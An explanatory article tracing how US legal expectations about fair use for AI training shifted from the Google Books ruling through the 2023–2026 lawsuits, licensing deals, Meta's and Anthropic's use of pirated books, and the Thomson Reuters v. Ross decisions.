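# How expectations about AI training and copyright shifted from 2022 to 2025

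## Why AI training was expected to be fair use

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures and sound. Copyright covers most of that material, and developers have generally copied it without asking the owners. In the United States, whether this is legal depends mainly on fair use, a defence that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Up to 2022, many AI companies and a number of legal scholars expected American courts to accept the defence. By the end of 2025, copyright owners had filed dozens of lawsuits, judges had issued three conflicting rulings, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. The earlier expectation rested largely on *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit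 about a search engine for library books.

### How training copies a work

A developer who trains a language model first needs a copy of every text in the training set. The developer downloads web pages or obtains books as files, strips out menus, formatting and duplicates, and stores the cleaned text. Software then tokenises the text by cutting it into short pieces, often parts of words, and replacing each piece with a number, which creates another complete copy in a different notation. During training, the computer loads batches of these numbers into memory, has the model predict each next piece, and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce its errors.

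In October 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office requested comments on intellectual property protection for AI. OpenAI's response, *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of GPT-2, a language model trained on over 8 million documents. The company acknowledged that analysing such a collection "necessarily involves first making copies". Benjamin Sobel, then a law student, had published *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* in 2017. In his own response, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019), he identified the assembly of the dataset as the clearest potential infringement. Training may copy the data thousands more times, but he thought those short-lived copies mattered little, because a court that excused the first copy would excuse them too.

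The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey pointed out in *Fair Learning* (2021) that a copy can infringe even if it never leaves the developer's servers. An owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proving loss. For a million registered works, the minimum is $750 million.

### Fair use and its four factors

Courts developed fair use long before Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The section lists four factors for a judge to consider:

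1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, for instance whether it is factual or fictional;
3. the amount taken, in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The copier has to prove fair use. There is no formula for weighing the factors, and the statute does not specify which purposes favour the copier. Pierre Leval, a federal judge, proposed a test in a 1990 article, and the Supreme Court adopted it in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a case about a rap group's parody of a ballad. Under this test, the first factor favours the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that it "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the use, the less it matters that the copier makes money.

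The legal meaning of "transformative" differs from the everyday one. Turning a novel into a film changes it a great deal, but the right to make the film belongs to the novelist. Courts look for a purpose different from the original's and a reason to borrow from that particular work. A parodist has to borrow from the song being mocked, but a satirist who uses the song to mock something else needs a separate justification.

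The fourth factor concerns market harm. In 1985 the Supreme Court called it "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". It is closely tied to the first factor, because a copy that serves a different purpose is less likely to replace the original.

### What the court decided about Google Books

From 2004, major research libraries, including those of Michigan, Harvard and Stanford, selected books from their collections for Google to scan. Google scanned more than 20 million books, most of them out of print and the vast majority non-fiction. It extracted the text, built an index, kept the scans on secure servers and let each library download copies of its own books. Google did not ask the authors for permission, and in 2005 several of them sued, together with the Authors Guild.

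A user who searched Google Books for a word saw a list of the books containing it, the number of times it appeared in each, and at most three "snippets" from each book, each about an eighth of a page long. Repeating the search brought up the same snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, and it showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.

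Leval wrote the appeal court's opinion, which ruled for Google. On the first factor, the judges held that copying books to make them searchable was "highly transformative" because it gave the public information about the books. Snippets served the same purpose. For example, someone looking for works on Einstein's theories could see from a snippet that "Einstein" in one book was the name of the author's cat. Google's profit motive did not outweigh this transformative purpose. The second factor did not affect the outcome, and the judges said the result would have been the same for novels as for the non-fiction books in the case.

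Google had copied every book in full, which would normally count against it under the third fair use factor. But searching half a book cannot reliably show whether a word appears in it, so the search function required the whole text. The judges were concerned with how much the public could see. Researchers working for the plaintiffs' lawyers spent weeks running searches and recovered less than 16% of any book, in scattered fragments.

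The Second Circuit accepted that Google's snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, for example, can read "1921" in a snippet and skip the biography, but copyright does not cover facts. The judges required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market and did not find one. They also rejected the argument that Google had deprived authors of licence fees, because the licences in question let people read substantial parts of a book. The holding applied only to snippet view as Google then ran it, and the opinion said the authors' claim would have been "strong" if Google had opened the digitised books to the public.

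Other appeal courts had already allowed copying inside a machine when the public saw no copy. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The Fourth Circuit, in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), let a plagiarism-detection service copy whole student papers for comparison. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit approved a library search tool that ran on Google's scans and displayed no text. The law professor James Grimmelmann summed up the trend by writing that "copyright has concluded that reading by robots doesn't count", and added that this had happened almost by accident (Grimmelmann 2015).

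### From book search to AI training

The case for training extends these rulings by a short argument:

1. Copyright protects an author's expression, the particular way of putting things, and leaves facts, ideas and general patterns free.
2. Copying a whole work inside a computer is fair if the aim is to extract the free elements and the public does not receive the expression.
3. Training extracts patterns from millions of works, and nobody reads the training copies.
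4. The finished model does not supply the public with those works or with substitutes for them.

Training is fair use if the rule about copying inside a computer holds and the descriptions of training and the finished model are accurate. The rule had good support by 2015, but the descriptions are factual claims that fit some systems better than others. A face-recognition system uses the geometry of a face in a photograph, not the photographer's choice of lighting. Sobel, the main sceptic, agreed that fair use would cover such a system, but had doubts about models that write, compose or paint.

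Some doubted that such models avoid using authors' expression. In 2016 Google researchers trained a program on BookCorpus, a collection of thousands of e-books that included unauthorised copies of novels. The work could make the company's automatic email replies more conversational. A Google spokesman called this fair use and said the language of fiction was "much more varied and rich" than that of most non-fiction. Sobel replied that varied and rich expression is exactly what copyright protects. A Google lawyer, writing in a personal capacity, maintained that the program had analysed only the building blocks of language. Lemley and Casey, who favoured fair use, conceded that the case was closer for systems trained to produce expressive works, which they wrote "copy expression for expression's sake".

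Google's tool also pointed readers to books, which was the justification for copying them. A chatbot's answer is usually not about any book in the training set. *Sega* supports the developers on this point, since Accolade's games were not about Sega's games either. But Accolade copied to reach functional code that copyright does not protect, so the comparison depends on what a model takes from a novel, which is disputed.

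Google had designed the limits on its snippets and could prove how well they worked, but a generative model has no fixed limit on how much of a text it can reproduce. OpenAI wrote that well-constructed systems generally do not reproduce their training data, and that a copyright owner could sue over the output if one did. Sobel described an extreme counterexample, a model that a master's student trained in 2016 on every frame of the film *Blade Runner*. It produced a blurred but partly recognisable version of the film, and Warner Brothers briefly demanded that version's removal from Vimeo. Because the student had built the model to reproduce the film, the example shows only that a model can store a work and is little evidence of how often ordinary models do.

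The copies also came from different sources. Google scanned library books, so the judges never had to consider a defendant who had downloaded books from a pirate site. OpenAI's comment discussed scraping websites but not using pirated books, which later proved very expensive for Anthropic.

The largest difference is competition, because Google Books did not write books. Sobel gave the example of Jukedeck, a start-up that used software to compose background music and licensed it for less than a conventional recording would cost. He argued that such a system could take work from composers even if none of its tracks copied any of theirs. OpenAI argued that copyright covers only expression, so a rival that copies no expression does no harm the law recognises, and that society should address lost livelihoods through taxation and redistribution. The Roosevelt example in the Google opinion supports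 OpenAI's reading of copyright. However, Sobel noticed that in the same opinion the court credited Google with withholding snippets of cookbooks and dictionaries because the snippets might replace the book, although much of what readers want from such books is fact. The precedent did not settle whether competition without copying counts as harm, a question judges later took up as market dilution.

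Sobel also thought owners might have a licensing market to lose. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit had refused fair use to a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a centre to sell permission. He observed that internet platforms already obtained rights to their users' writing through their terms of service. Lemley and Casey thought the argument about lost licensing fees was circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already required one. They also thought it impractical to find and pay millions of owners.

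### Who held the view, and how firmly

OpenAI was the most confident. It told the patent office that training was "clearly highly transformative", that its case was stronger than Google's had been, and that it expected courts to "straightforwardly deem any challenged training to be non-expressive fair use". A few pages later the company conceded a "lack of case law on point" and complained of "substantial legal uncertainty". Both statements supported its aim of getting the question settled in its favour.

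Industry groups agreed. The CCIA and Internet Association, which represented technology companies, asked the office to state clearly that fair use permits the copying, and Engine, a lobby for start-ups, argued that existing law allowed it. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was less sure, and wrote in *Comment on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* of "existing legal ambiguity" that burdened small firms most.

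The scholars whom OpenAI cited had been more guarded than OpenAI, or had been writing about something else. Matthew Sag's 2009 article *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, which OpenAI quoted, proposed that courts should not treat copying for "purely nonexpressive purposes, such as the automated extraction of data" as infringement. It appeared a decade before GPT-2. Grimmelmann's *Copyright for Literate Robots* described a rule, and its abstract warned of the rule's "odd consequences". OpenAI also quoted Sobel's warning that a ban on training would have "disastrous ramifications", but his article presented that as one side of a dilemma. On the other side, a victory for the developers could divert income from the authors whose work had made the models possible.

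Lemley and Casey wanted the developers to win but saw "a risk" that they would lose. They expected judges to notice that rich companies were copying entire works for profit from "small, sympathetic plaintiffs", and they cited a recent decision against TVEyes, a service that made television news searchable. The 2020 abstract of *Fair Learning* said it was "not clear" that courts would accept even the training of self-driving cars. Sobel did not predict that generative systems would lose, but he thought it far from obvious that fair use would or should excuse them.

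Supporters and sceptics agreed that systems that extract facts, such as search engines and plagiarism detectors, were "safely fair use", but there was never a consensus about generative models. The firm predictions about those came mainly from companies that needed training to be fair use and from their trade associations. The academics closest to them argued that the defence ought to succeed but warned that it might fail. Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, later wrote that the companies were relying on "a handful of technology-driven judicial decisions". None of those decisions concerned a generative model, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no American court had decided whether training one was fair use.

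## Lawsuits, licences and how AI companies obtained text after ChatGPT

The first suit over a generative model came a few weeks before ChatGPT. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, OpenAI and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, over Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code and was trained on code posted on GitHub. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the programmers relied on breach of open-source licences and on a statute that forbids removing information such as an author's name, so the case mostly avoided the question of fair use. A California judge dismissed most of their claims in 2024, and their appeal on the statute was still before the Ninth Circuit in August 2026.

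Artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023, and book authors followed that summer. In July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued OpenAI and Meta, alleging that both had trained models on pirated copies of their books. Some authors argued that a model trained on their books, and everything it wrote, was an unlawful adaptation of them. Judges rejected those theories in late 2023 and early 2024, but the narrower claim that developers had copied the books to train their models survived. Meta did not dispute that it had copied them, so its case depended on whether the copying was fair use.

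The Authors Guild, which had fought Google over book scanning, sued OpenAI in September 2023.

### What the New York Times added

On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It was the first major media organisation to challenge the use of its work to train chatbots, according to Fortune (2023). Its *Complaint* (2023) differed from the authors' suits in two ways relevant to market harm.

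The Times showed ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its journalism almost word for word. The Authors Guild's *New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement* highlighted a five-part, Pulitzer-winning series on predatory lending in New York City's taxi industry that took 18 months and 600 interviews. Readers normally pay for such articles. Google had won its case over book search partly by proving how little of any book a searcher could see, and the Times alleged that OpenAI had no comparable limit.

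OpenAI called the suit "without merit", and in January 2024 it described verbatim output as a rare bug that the Times had provoked with manipulative prompts. The prompts bear on the argument about lost sales, because a person who has to paste in the start of an article to get the rest is unlikely to be using ChatGPT to avoid a subscription. The output is still evidence that the model has stored the text in some form. Lemley and Cooper noted in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that American courts had yet to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work counts as a copy of it.

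The other new element was that the Times could point to a specific lost sale. It had approached OpenAI and Microsoft about a licence in April 2023, but the talks produced no agreement. OpenAI had since signed contracts with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, so the Times could say that OpenAI paid some publishers for the kind of material it had taken from others. The Times accused the companies of trying to "free-ride" on its investment, put the damages in the billions of dollars and, as DW reported in *ChatGPT*, asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles.

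In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases, including those of the Times and the Authors Guild, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. He let claims about ChatGPT's output go forward that year. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) described the question as still open that November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

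### How many suits

The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World keeps a running tally of American lawsuits against AI companies. Its *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) included 46 suits at the end of June 2025 and 51 in mid-September, and its October status report (2025) listed 52. The total was 65 by early December and 90 by the following March. The site's map, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), showed 138 on 29 August 2026. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) listed eight more suits filed that month.

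These totals overstate the number of separate disputes. The site counts a suit even if a judge later merges it with another or the plaintiff drops it, and it includes some that are not about training, such as Google's case against the scraping company SerpApi. Even so, the number of disputes has grown, and they extend well beyond the chatbot makers. In autumn 2025 authors sued Apple and Salesforce over books from shadow libraries. The companies behind the Grok model have since faced three suits over allegedly pirated books, as Law360 reported in *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Of the 65 suits filed by December 2025, 52 began in two federal districts, Northern California and Southern New York, so a small group of judges has made most of the early decisions.

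### A market in licences

While some owners sued, others sold. Few of the parties published their prices, and most of the figures below come from the press.

| Date | Buyer and seller | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI and the Associated Press | access to part of the news archive; price not public |
| December 2023 | OpenAI and Axel Springer | three years; price not public |
| early 2024 | Google and Reddit | about $60 million a year |
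| May 2024 | OpenAI and News Corp | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| November 2024 | Microsoft and HarperCollins | $5,000 per book for three years, half of it to the author |
| May 2025 | Amazon and the New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Reuters reported the Reddit price in February 2024. In its share prospectus that month, Reddit put the total value of its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the figures for News Corp and later for the Times. HarperCollins confirmed that it was offering authors a deal for selected non-fiction titles but did not name the buyer, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft.

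The music and film companies reached agreements later, after suing. The three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month and planned to launch music-making services with them. As of August 2026, Sony had settled with neither and Universal was still suing Suno. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license its characters for OpenAI's video generator Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *US Courts Poised to Shape the Future of AI Copyright Battles* (2026). That deal is hard to treat as a price for training data, because it concerned what users could generate and the announced investment went from the copyright owner to the AI company.

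Suing one developer is consistent with selling to another, because the lawsuit gives other developers a reason to pay and the owner can use the paid licence as evidence in court. The Times sold a licence to Amazon while its case against OpenAI continued, and Disney signed with OpenAI while it was suing the image generator Midjourney.

### Why a sale to one company can count against another

The fourth fair use factor covers the "potential market" for a work as well as its existing sales. If developers regularly pay for training rights, a copyright owner can argue that the fee it loses when a developer copies without paying is market harm. The Second Circuit accepted this kind of argument in *Texaco*, the photocopying case, but limited it to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, each new training licence strengthens the market-harm argument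 for owners who have not signed one.

Lemley and Casey objected that this reasoning is circular, because the court is deciding whether the copier owed a fee. Suppose a novelist offers to license quotations to reviewers. Every reviewer who quotes without paying then deprives the novelist of a fee, and if that counted as harm, no reviewer could rely on fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the general point in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that in every fair use case the owner loses a potential market if that market consists of licences for the disputed use. Appeal courts in California and New York have therefore refused to count lost fees for transformative uses. Chhabria and his colleague William Alsup, who ruled on Anthropic's training two days earlier, both applied that rule and gave no weight to the authors' lost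 training fees.

Under this objection, the contracts' relevance depends on the first factor, because the rule against counting lost fees applies only where the use is transformative. A judge who thinks a model is trained to do much the same job as the works it copies can count the fees, and the contracts then show that the loss is more than theoretical. *Texaco* is still binding in New York, where Stein is hearing the OpenAI cases, but so is a later Second Circuit decision that adopted that rule for transformative uses.

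The contracts also vary in what they prove. A developer may pay to avoid a lawsuit, and such a payment is better evidence of legal risk than of anyone's rights. Many of the deals also include things that fair use would not provide. The Associated Press sold access to its archive, Reddit sold an organised feed of new posts, and News Corp let OpenAI display its journalism in answers. The HarperCollins deal is better evidence of a market for training itself. Anyone could buy its books in a shop, so the $5,000 was largely a payment for permission.

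### How Meta and Anthropic got their books

Lemley and Casey had predicted that finding and paying millions of copyright owners would be impractical. Lawsuits have since made public what happened when two companies considered doing so.

Meta wanted books because they are long, consistent and well written, which helps a model handle long stretches of text. About two-thirds of the training data for its first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and Meta's staff kept asking for more books. The company first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. At $5,000 a title, the price HarperCollins later obtained, that would have licensed 20,000 books.

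Meta's licensing talks with publishers went badly. Individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation sold those rights collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights had them only for particular regions. Some publishers seem to have ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price.

Meta had already downloaded LibGen, a shadow library, in October 2022. It planned to test whether the books improved the model and, if they did, to license those or similar works. In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies themselves. It confirmed that LibGen held most of the books it had been trying to license from certain publishers, then abandoned the negotiations. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries.

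Meta fetched these collections by torrenting, a method in which a computer downloads small pieces of a file from many other users and, by default, uploads pieces to others at the same time. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the sharing of finished files, but it apparently didn't stop sharing during downloads. When Chhabria ruled on training, the parties still disputed how much Meta had redistributed. The amount matters because giving pirated books to strangers is much harder to defend as a step in training a model.

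Anthropic first pirated books and later bought them. According to Judge Alsup's account in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could have bought books from many places but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. He downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen in June 2021, and Anthropic took at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. The company kept the files in a permanent internal library and trained models on selections from it.

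Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it did not delete them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars", a small fraction of what as many books would have cost at HarperCollins's rate. Buying the books made the copies lawful to own, but authors earned nothing from the second-hand sales or from the training.

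At this stage of the case, Alsup had to read disputed facts in the authors' favour, and he was clearly unimpressed by Anthropic, so his description of its motives may be harsher than it would have been after a trial. But the sequence of downloads and purchases comes from the company's own documents and testimony.

Both records give mixed evidence about the licensing market. Meta met obstacles, which supports the view that the market for book rights barely worked in 2023. But Meta stopped trying to license books once it knew it could get the same ones free, and Anthropic barely began. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon did so with a major publisher. Developers who expected fair use to cover training also had little reason to build a licensing market, because it would have suggested that training required a licence.

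All of Anthropic's pirate downloads and Meta's first one came before ChatGPT's release, at a time when the public debate was about scraping websites.

### Less disclosure, more opt-outs

As the lawsuits arrived, developers said less about their data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed its sources and their proportions, including two collections it called only Books1 and Books2. Its report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave no details of the training set, citing competition and safety. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, named Books3. Five months later, its paper on Llama 2 referred only to publicly available sources. The companies did not give copyright as the reason, but naming a pirated collection carried an obvious legal risk. Silverman and her co-plaintiffs could use Meta's paper to link Books3 directly to Llama. In the New York litigation, the parties have since fought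 over why OpenAI deleted two datasets of books taken from LibGen.

Developers also began to let website owners opt out of AI training. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its web crawler, GPTBot, so that a site could block it with a line in robots.txt, the file that lists a site's instructions for automated visitors. Google offered a similar control in September. Many sites used these controls. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set drawn from the web, and found that within a year owners had fully restricted more than a quarter of its most important, actively maintained sources. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and a block does not affect text that a developer has already collected or stop it from collecting a novelist's book from a pirate site.

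Business customers worried about being sued for using a model's output. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to pay the legal costs and any damages of commercial customers who faced copyright claims over its Copilot products, if they had left the built-in filters on. Google followed in October and OpenAI in November. These promises helped to sell the products and showed that the companies had some confidence about output. Copyright owners got nothing from them. The promises also didn't show what the companies thought about the legality of training, because the developers were already the defendants in lawsuits over it.

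### What each side predicted

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office invited comments on AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, replied that investors had put in billions of dollars on the understanding that current law allowed the copying needed for training. It warned that copyright liability would kill or seriously hamper the development of AI models, and that licensing could not work at the necessary scale. The firm was lobbying as well as forecasting. The money already spent shows that investors expected to win or to be able to afford any bill, but it does not give a court a reason to agree with them.

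OpenAI told the office that training was fair use and in line with earlier technology cases. A few months later, it told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. OpenAI had relied mainly on precedent in 2019, but by the end of 2023 it was also arguing that copyrighted material was necessary. That argument supports requiring AI companies to pay for the material as much as it supports letting them copy it for free.

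Researchers who had no product to defend were more careful. Peter Henderson and colleagues, a Stanford group that included Lemley, published *Foundation Models and Fair Use* in March 2023, nine months before the Times sued. They wrote that fair use was not guaranteed and that the risk rose when a model's output resembled a protected work and could affect its market. When they gave models the openings of well-known books, some continued with long verbatim passages, and one reproduced the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The Times would later use the same kind of evidence. The group recommended technical measures, such as filtering training data and outputs, to keep models closer to what courts had allowed. Meta's later efforts to stop Llama from reproducing books were consistent with this advice. In tests for the litigation, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce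 more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

Jacqueline Charlesworth made the fullest case for copyright owners in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, first circulated in 2024, which argued that the fair use defence fails on all four factors. She rejected the claim that models extract only facts about language, arguing that training encodes the expression in the works and exploits it to generate more expression. She thought the cases won by search engines and game makers gave developers little support, because those defendants had copied for limited purposes that did not depend on how well the originals were written. She also rejected the claim that licensing was impossible, and could point to the deals of 2023 and 2024 as examples. Her argument about expression was strong where developers had chosen books for the quality of their prose, as both Meta and Anthropic had. Her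 prediction that the defence would fail was less secure, because it required judges to see a chatbot's purpose as close to a novel's.

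## Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the first ruling against AI training

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, on 11 February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas became the first American judge to decide whether AI training was fair use. He ruled that Ross, a start-up, had infringed copyright by training a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Thomson Reuters had sued in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and Ross's software was not a generative model. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first decision on AI training by an American appeals court.

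### What Ross built

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to ask questions in plain language instead of constructing keyword searches. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in her opinion for the appeal court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, that a lawyer typed a question and the software picked out relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It returned the passages verbatim and composed no text itself. Anyone may copy a court opinion, so the dispute was about the training, not the output.

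Ross needed examples to teach the program which passages answer which questions, and Westlaw already had something similar in its headnotes. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of the legal points in an opinion and place them above the text. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises, so it pairs a statement of law with a passage that supports it.

Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) noted that LegalEase had told the drafters not to simply copy and paste. Ross then converted the memos into machine-readable form and used them to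 train the program to recognize responsive passages.

Even so, Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but were worded quite differently from the court opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he thought he could judge the similarity without an expert because he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself.

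Ross competed with Westlaw for customers. It ran advertisements comparing the two services and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross. The company closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

### Why Judge Bibas changed his mind

Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, was hearing the case in the federal trial court in Delaware. In September 2023 he left fair use to a jury, because he thought the answer depended on disputed facts about how the software learned. The copying could be transformative, as it had been in the *Sega* case about game code, if Ross had used the headnotes only to study patterns of legal language, but not if it had used them to replicate the drafting of Westlaw's editors. He also left market harm to the jury, including whether the public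 gained more from protecting the creator or the copier.

Judge Stephanos Bibas postponed the trial a few days before it was due to begin in August 2024 and invited both sides to argue the matter again. He opened his new opinion by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", a line the ABA Journal quoted. He wrote that he had studied the materials more closely and that his first ruling "had not gone far enough".

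On the first factor, he now relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let Andy Warhol base an illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made extra versions, and when Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one to Vanity Fair's publisher for $10,000. Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the portrait by giving it a new meaning. The Supreme Court focused on how the foundation had used the picture. It had licensed it to illustrate a magazine about Prince, much as Goldsmith sold her photographs. When a commercial use shares the original's purpose so closely, the first factor favours the copyright owner unless the copier has another justification.

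*Warhol* came four months before Bibas first ruled, so it cannot fully explain the reversal. He also moved from asking in 2023 what the software had taken from the headnotes to asking in 2025 why Ross had wanted them. Because Ross took them "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool", Bibas held that the use was not transformative. On that view, how the software learned no longer mattered, and a jury did not need to decide it.

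*Sega* and similar cases no longer helped Ross either, because copying had been necessary in those cases but not in this one, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

Bibas found that the second and third factors favoured Ross. In 2023 he had left the jury to decide how original the headnotes were. He now held that they were creative enough for copyright but not very creative, which made copying them easier to excuse under the second factor. The third factor favoured Ross because Ross never showed its users the headnotes.

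On the fourth factor, Bibas considered both the market for legal research, where Ross was trying to replace Westlaw, and the market for AI training data, where Thomson Reuters might sell its headnotes. He did not require proof that the second market already existed, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Ross had to show that it would harm neither market, and Bibas found its evidence insufficient. Lemley and Casey's objection that lost licence fees are a circular harm applies to the market for training data, but not to the customers Ross hoped to take from Westlaw.

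Each side won two factors, and Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters because "factor two matters less than the others, and factor four matters more", as the law firm Debevoise (2025) reported.

### What the appeal court decided

At the parties' request, Bibas let the Third Circuit consider before any trial whether the Westlaw material was original and whether Ross's use was fair. Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for their copying.

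At the hearing on 11 June 2026, Ross conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Ross relied heavily on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a Third Circuit decision from that April. The court had held that UpCodes, a searchable website of building codes, was probably making fair use of copyrighted technical standards when it republished those that had become part of the law. But the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had better evidence of market harm, so Sterne Kessler thought the precedent might hurt Ross as much as help it.

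The three judges ruled for Thomson Reuters. They issued their opinion under seal and made it public the next day. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" despite the talk about the future of legal technology.

The main fair use argument was about the first factor. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), the judges accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform for the same purpose. The judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

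Ross cited the Google Books decision because Google had also copied text that its users mostly never saw. The judges replied that searching for books serves a different purpose from reading them. Google's tool could also lead a searcher to buy a book, they said, but Ross's tool did not send anyone to Westlaw.

It also cited the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the Java programming language's code in its Android phone system. The judges read these as cases about necessity, because the copiers needed code that worked with someone else's system and could not get it any other way. LegalEase could have written its questions from millions of free court opinions, but Ross used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court held that, unlike necessity, "ease is not a justification for copying."

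The appeal judges departed from Bibas on the third factor. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,000, so the figure presumably covers every headnote in dispute, not just the 2,243.) The judges decided that Ross had taken more than it needed, because it could have used the opinions instead. They also treated each headnote as a complete work. Bibas had looked at how much of Westlaw's text reached the public, the test that had helped Google, and by that measure Ross had taken nothing. A developer that trains on whole books but blocks the model from repeating them would much prefer Bibas's test.

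The second factor still slightly favored Ross, and the fourth favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. In a footnote, the court noted that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court was unsure how much good faith still matters in fair use, but counted this against Ross to the extent that it does.

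### The disagreement over training licences

Commentators disagree about whether the appeal court relied on a market for training licences. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported a general rule that training is not fair use when a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would greatly help publishers, because developers have signed licences since 2023.

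Montgomery-Reeves announced a narrower holding. She wrote that Ross's use was unfair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material "for a highly similar purpose". Neither reason depends on a market for licences existing. Brinsa's account of the fourth factor also mentions only the substitute for Westlaw.

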